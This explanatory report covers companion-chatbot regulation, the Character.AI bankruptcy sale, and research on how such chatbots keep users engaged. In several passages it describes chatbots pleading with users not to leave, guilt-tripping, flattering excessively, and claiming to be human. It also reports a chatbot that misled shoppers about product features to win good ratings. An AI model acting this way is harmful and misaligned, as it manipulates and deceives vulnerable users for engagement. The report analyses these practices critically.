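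Under US bankruptcy law, a company can sell personal data in breach of its own privacy policy only if a judge approves the sale, after an independent ombudsman has had the chance to advise on users' privacy. According to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, the buyer's original $10 million offer depended on a court order letting it take over the chats without asking users for consent again.

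In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company insists that it is not selling data to a data buyer. It says that the new owner will keep the app running, and that users' information must transfer so they can keep their characters and chat histories. It also says that under-18s' accounts and associated data will not transfer. That addresses the 2.1 million accounts that the states say belong to minors, but a child who gave a false birthdate may count as an adult, as could someone who wrote messages at 15 and has since turned 18.

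Illinois warns that a buyer of Character Technologies' assets could reverse the limits on minors, because the company adopted them voluntarily. The company wants to sell the assets free of existing claims, so people with such claims may have to seek payment from what is left of the company. Kentucky could still pursue the two founders, whom it sued personally.

The court has not yet approved the sale. Judge Shannon is due to hear it on 7 and 8 December, and the company hopes to complete it by the end of the month. If no buyer takes over, the app will close, according to KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*. People who still talk to a character every night would lose it, so the most dependent users may gain the most from a transfer that privacy campaigners oppose. If each user were asked for consent to transfer their conversations, those who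 agreed could keep their companions, and people who left long ago and never replied would still be protected. The buyer would then own fewer conversations and might pay less.

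## Which laws and design changes address these tactics, and do they work?

Character.AI adopted its limits on minors voluntarily, so a new owner could drop them unless a law required them. Several governments have regulated companion chatbots, and their laws differ most on how a chatbot may respond when a user tries to leave.

| Law | In force from | Regular reminders | Manipulative goodbyes | Penalty |
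|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | February 2025 | None | Illegal only if significant harm is likely | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| New York's companion statute | November 2025 | Every 3 hours | Not mentioned | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | Every 3 hours for known minors | Not mentioned | Injured users can claim at least $1,000 per violation |
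| China's interim measures | July 2026 | Every 2 hours | Illegal for all users | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), or closure |
| Connecticut's SB 5 | January 2027 | Every hour for minors, every 3 hours for adults | Illegal for minors | The attorney general can sue under consumer law |

### New York and California

New York's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), requires companies to look for signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to a crisis service. It took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. It covers only systems that remember past conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. Because a system must do all three, a company might escape the law by removing the unprompted questions. The statute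 also exempts products designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, which could exclude ChatGPT even when someone treats it as a girlfriend.

The California Legislature's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, with exceptions such as customer service. It requires companies to have a suicide protocol. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that the chatbot is an AI, remind them to take breaks and take reasonable measures against sexual images. This gives companies a reason not to ask users their age, because a company that doesn't ask will know about fewer minors.

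People injured by a violation can sue, and Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) advises companies to comply promptly because of that risk. A violation that injured 10,000 people could cost a company at least $10 million. But it would be hard to prove that a missing break reminder had injured anyone.

An earlier version of the bill would have required reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. That might have covered Linky's slot-machine games. Technology trade associations opposed the bill, and the final law has no such clause. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that SB 300, a later California bill against manipulative engagement techniques,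 cleared a committee in August 2026.

### Connecticut and China

Connecticut's law, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), names many of the tactics that researchers have found in companion apps. If a company knows or has reason to believe that a user is under 18, it must have measures to stop the chatbot from:

- acting distressed, lonely, guilty or abandoned when the user wants to leave, cut down or delete the account
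- praising the user excessively or building a romantic bond
- prompting the user to come to it for emotional support, or discouraging breaks
- isolating the user from family and friends, or encouraging secrets from parents
- saying that a gift or purchase is necessary to keep the relationship going

The ban applies to techniques "intended to extend interaction". If a model pleaded with users to stay only because it was imitating clingy lovers from fiction, the company could argue that it never intended to extend the interaction. A separate clause forbids optimising engagement in ways that disregard the law's safeguards, and it might apply to a company that kept such pleas because they prolonged conversations. The safeguards must meet or exceed "industry standards", which may be low in an industry where many characters are needy. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* also notes that the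 law does not define "inappropriate emotional dependence".

Connecticut's list does not include the hook that kept people chatting longest in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, in which the chatbot had "one more thing" to say. A state lawyer would therefore have to argue that this hook was designed to discourage users from taking a break.

China's rule would easily cover hooks that keep users from leaving a conversation. Under Article 19, translated in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), when a user asks to leave by pressing a button, speaking or typing a keyword, the company must stop the service promptly and must not obstruct the user by continuing the conversation. The measures also prohibit excessive flattery that induces dependence and damages real relationships. Companies may not aim to replace social contact or cause addiction, and they may not offer minors a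 virtual partner or relative.

China's December 2025 draft left it unclear whether the rules would cover almost every chatbot, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) considered critical to their effect. The final text excludes work assistants, customer service and similar products unless they involve ongoing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the rules probably do not reach companies based abroad. The largest fine equals only two days of New York's maximum daily penalty, so the power to close a service is a greater threat to companies than the fine.

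### Would EU law protect a lonely adult?

Suppose a 45-year-old man who lives alone tells his companion chatbot good night at eleven. It replies, "Please don't leave, I need you!" and he stays until one. Two prohibitions in Article 5 of the AI Act might apply.

One clause of the EU AI Act prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a social or economic situation. The European Commission's guidelines count emotional susceptibility as a vulnerability, according to DLA Piper (2025), but it must still result from one of the listed causes. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report by a European consumer organisation and a university law clinic, concludes that loneliness and grief fall outside the clause. A lonely user might be covered if the loneliness stemmed from a disability.

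The other prohibits harmful manipulation of anyone. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

- **The system is on the market or in use.** The app meets this condition.
- **It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.** The plea could qualify even if nobody designed it, because the guidelines cover systems that learn manipulation from their training data or from human feedback. They exclude "merely incidental" manipulation if the company took suitable precautions.
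- **The technique materially distorts behaviour.** This means seriously impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision. Two extra hours might count, but the 26 seconds that this plea added on average in the experiment would not.
- **The distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.** One late night would hardly qualify, but months of lost sleep and neglected friends might.

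BEUC complains that the harm threshold often excludes psychological harm. The Act's preamble does mention psychological health and harms that accumulate over time, so the greater difficulty may be proving the harm. A regulator would have to show a plausible link between the pleas and the man's decline, when loneliness alone might explain both his late nights and his low mood. The guidelines also say Article 5 should be read narrowly, because breaches carry the Act's highest fines. A case would almost certainly need more than one message to succeed, though a year of them might be enough.

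Europe's best-known penalty against a companion app is the €5 million fine that Italy's data protection authority announced in May 2025 against Luka, the company behind Replika. According to BEUC, Luka was fined because it had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, its privacy policy was inadequate and its age checks were insufficient. None of these grounds concerns manipulation, so a company could correct all three problems and still have its characters beg users to stay.

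### What is still pending?

BEUC wants the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act to ban addictive features and exploitative personalisation. The Commission scheduled its proposal for late 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so new duties are probably years away.

In the United States, the GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify every user's age. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025, and it has not become law.

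In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they monitor harm to children. The orders are part of a study rather than a prosecution, and the FTC's similar study of social media took almost four years. Mills reports that three organisations have also filed a complaint with the FTC accusing Replika of deceptive marketing.

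### Do reminders that a chatbot is an AI help?

Most users already know they are talking to a machine. People in both the 15-minute loneliness experiment and the month-long British trial knew this and still responded emotionally.

Many people would rarely see a reminder that appears after three hours of continuous use. The heaviest user in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged 28 minutes a day. The public health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have argued that reminders could hurt isolated users by reminding them that the one companion they confide in isn't real. Researchers could test this hypothesis by randomly assigning users of a companion app to different notices.

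A clear answer is more useful than a notice to someone who asks whether a chatbot is human. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, asked chatbots on five services that question in November 2026. Characters on Character.AI, Nastia, Nomi and Kindroid claimed to be human or mostly human, while Pi and another Nastia character denied it. One of the characters that claimed to be human was playing Oscar Wilde, and few users would take that claim literally. New York and California require notices but do not forbid a character from contradicting them. Connecticut will require reasonable measures to prevent such claims, whether the user is an adult or a minor.

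### Can a prompt make people take a break?

TikTok tested a prompt that appeared after an hour of use, according to internal documents that became public in a 2024 lawsuit by Kentucky. Teenagers' average daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107. Teenagers could dismiss the prompt and keep using the app, and most seem to have done so.

Interrupting people before they start using an app seems to work better. In 2023, David Grüning and colleagues studied 280 users of one sec, an app that makes people wait before opening apps they have selected, then asks whether they still want to. Users gave up on 36% of their attempts to open those apps. By the sixth week, they were trying to open them 37% less often than in the first. But these users had installed one sec because they wanted to cut down, and the study had no comparison group.

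A pause may also work less well when people open an app out of loneliness than when they open it on impulse. Someone who opens a companion app because nobody else is awake may still be lonely ten seconds later. OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025, but no published experiment has tested whether they reduce unwanted use or improve sleep.

### How well do age checks work?

Estimating age from a selfie is harder to fool than asking for a birthdate, but it is imprecise. In a 2024 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, some of the best systems were off by about three years on average. That is accurate enough to separate most ten-year-olds from adults, but not a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old.

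A company can also infer age from what people write. Suppose an app has a million users, 100,000 of them minors, and its software correctly flags 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It would miss 10,000 minors and flag 45,000 adults, who would be a third of everyone flagged. Those adults would have to accept the children's version or prove their age, perhaps by uploading a passport to a company that already holds their intimate conversations.

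A phone or an independent service could confirm that someone is over 18 without passing on their name. This would reduce the loss of privacy, but somebody would still have to check the person's age once. There is also no published evidence that keeping minors off companion apps improves their wellbeing.

### Does it help to change what the chatbot says?

The case for limiting simulated need is stronger, because the relationship-seeking chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial increased attachment without improving emotional health. The researchers varied several traits together, so the trial doesn't show how much a ban on simulated distress alone would achieve.

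Experimental evidence also directly supports plain goodbyes, since people left sooner after a neutral farewell than after any of the manipulative ones. However, nobody has tested whether months of plain goodbyes help users sleep better or see more of their friends.

How a chatbot refers people in crisis to help may matter as much as whether it does. In a randomised trial on Koko, a peer-support platform, software identified users who might be in crisis. One group received the usual list of crisis services. The other group received the list too, but the software also asked what might stop them from making contact and responded to their concerns. People in the second group were 23% more likely to report using a service, as Adam Jaroszewski, Robert Morris and Matthew Nock reported in 2019. The trial relied on users' own reports, and many did not answer the follow-up. It also doesn't show whether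 lonely people who aren't in crisis will call a friend because a chatbot suggests it.

### Can companies train for long-term benefit?

The filters that Williams and colleagues tried did not reliably stop a chatbot from learning to manipulate users. Another approach is to collect users' ratings after they have seen how the chatbot's advice turned out. In *RLHS* (2025), Kaiqu Liang and colleagues tested this with a chatbot that advised shoppers. When trained on immediate ratings, the chatbot could please a customer by implying that a product had a feature it lacked. The researchers then simulated what happened after the purchase and collected the rating once the customer knew the result. Trained on these later ratings, the chatbot gave more truthful advice, and people in an online study were more satisfied and achieved their goals more often.

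It is hard to predict whether a year of evening conversations with a chatbot will leave someone with fewer friends. A company could ask users each month whether they were glad of the time they had spent with the chatbot, how they were sleeping and who they had seen, then train the chatbot to improve those answers. It would also need to survey former users, because the monthly answers would leave them out. There is no published test of this approach in a companion app.

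### What do developers promise?

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it does not aim to hold people's attention and cares less about time spent than about whether users did what they came to do. It also says it watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Two months later, the company set an internal target for more daily users. In October 2025, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, to instruct them to support users' ties to other people and not to encourage emotional reliance.

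In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship is good for them. The constitution allows Claude to give emotional support while helping the person find other sources of it. In its published work on its AI characters, by contrast, Meta measures success by increased use.

Promises like these can change how chatbots behave, at least on a company's own tests. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97% of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, up from 50% for the previous version. But OpenAI wrote both the standard and the test. When MIT researchers applied their own standard in ImpactBench, ten newer models from several companies avoided dependence-related behaviours only 35%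 of the time.

### How could outsiders check?

From January 2027, researchers could easily repeat the farewell audit by sending the same 200 goodbyes from two Connecticut accounts, one registered to a 16-year-old and the other to a 19-year-old. If the adult rate stayed near 37%, a gap of 15 percentage points between the accounts would be hard to attribute to chance. Repeating the test in a neighbouring state would show whether companies had changed their chatbots only where the law required it.

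Researchers cannot tell from transcripts which users stay longer or what happens to them afterwards. They need A/B test results broken down by users' loneliness, which regulators could require companies to provide. California will collect annual reports starting in July 2027, but only on crisis referrals and suicide protocols. China's measures require broader reporting. A company must assess its service before launch and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, and its report to provincial regulators must cover usage time and users' ages. The measures do not require anyone to publish the report.

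### Free speech, choice and the loss of support

American companies can argue that a chatbot's words are protected speech and that states may not ban them for their emotional content. A judge did not accept the speech argument at an early stage of the Garcia case, but no higher court has settled the question. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that courts have blocked a Virginia limit on minors' social media use and a Colorado law requiring health warnings. A December 2025 executive order also created a federal task force to challenge state AI laws, partly on free speech grounds, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*.

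A rule like China's Article 19 might be easier to defend in an American court than Connecticut's list of forbidden emotions, because it requires the service to stop when the user asks, regardless of what the character would have said next. It resembles a rule that lets people cancel a subscription without arguing with a salesperson.

Some adults want a companion that protests when they leave, as the BIMOBIMO user seemed to. A law could allow for this by requiring companions to say goodbye without protest by default and letting adults choose a clingier character. Some would choose one because they were lonely, but they would at least have decided before the character started pleading with them to stay.

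The most serious objection concerns people who have nobody else. DLA Piper (2026) warns that Connecticut's law may effectively ban chatbots for under-18s, because its definition seems to include every general-purpose chatbot and companies cannot fully control what a language model says. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill with a narrower definition for a similar reason. Connecticut's law requires safeguards rather than perfect results, but a cautious company might still exclude teenagers to avoid the risk.

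A ban would remove simulated romance and guilt-tripping, but also a place to describe a panic attack at 2 a.m. Vulnerable children who have nobody else to talk to would lose less if they could still use a chatbot that listens, refers them to help and lets them leave. Lawmakers who choose a ban could require companies to give users notice and hand them over to a human service. China's measures require a company to warn users before it closes a service, but not to help them find someone else to talk to.
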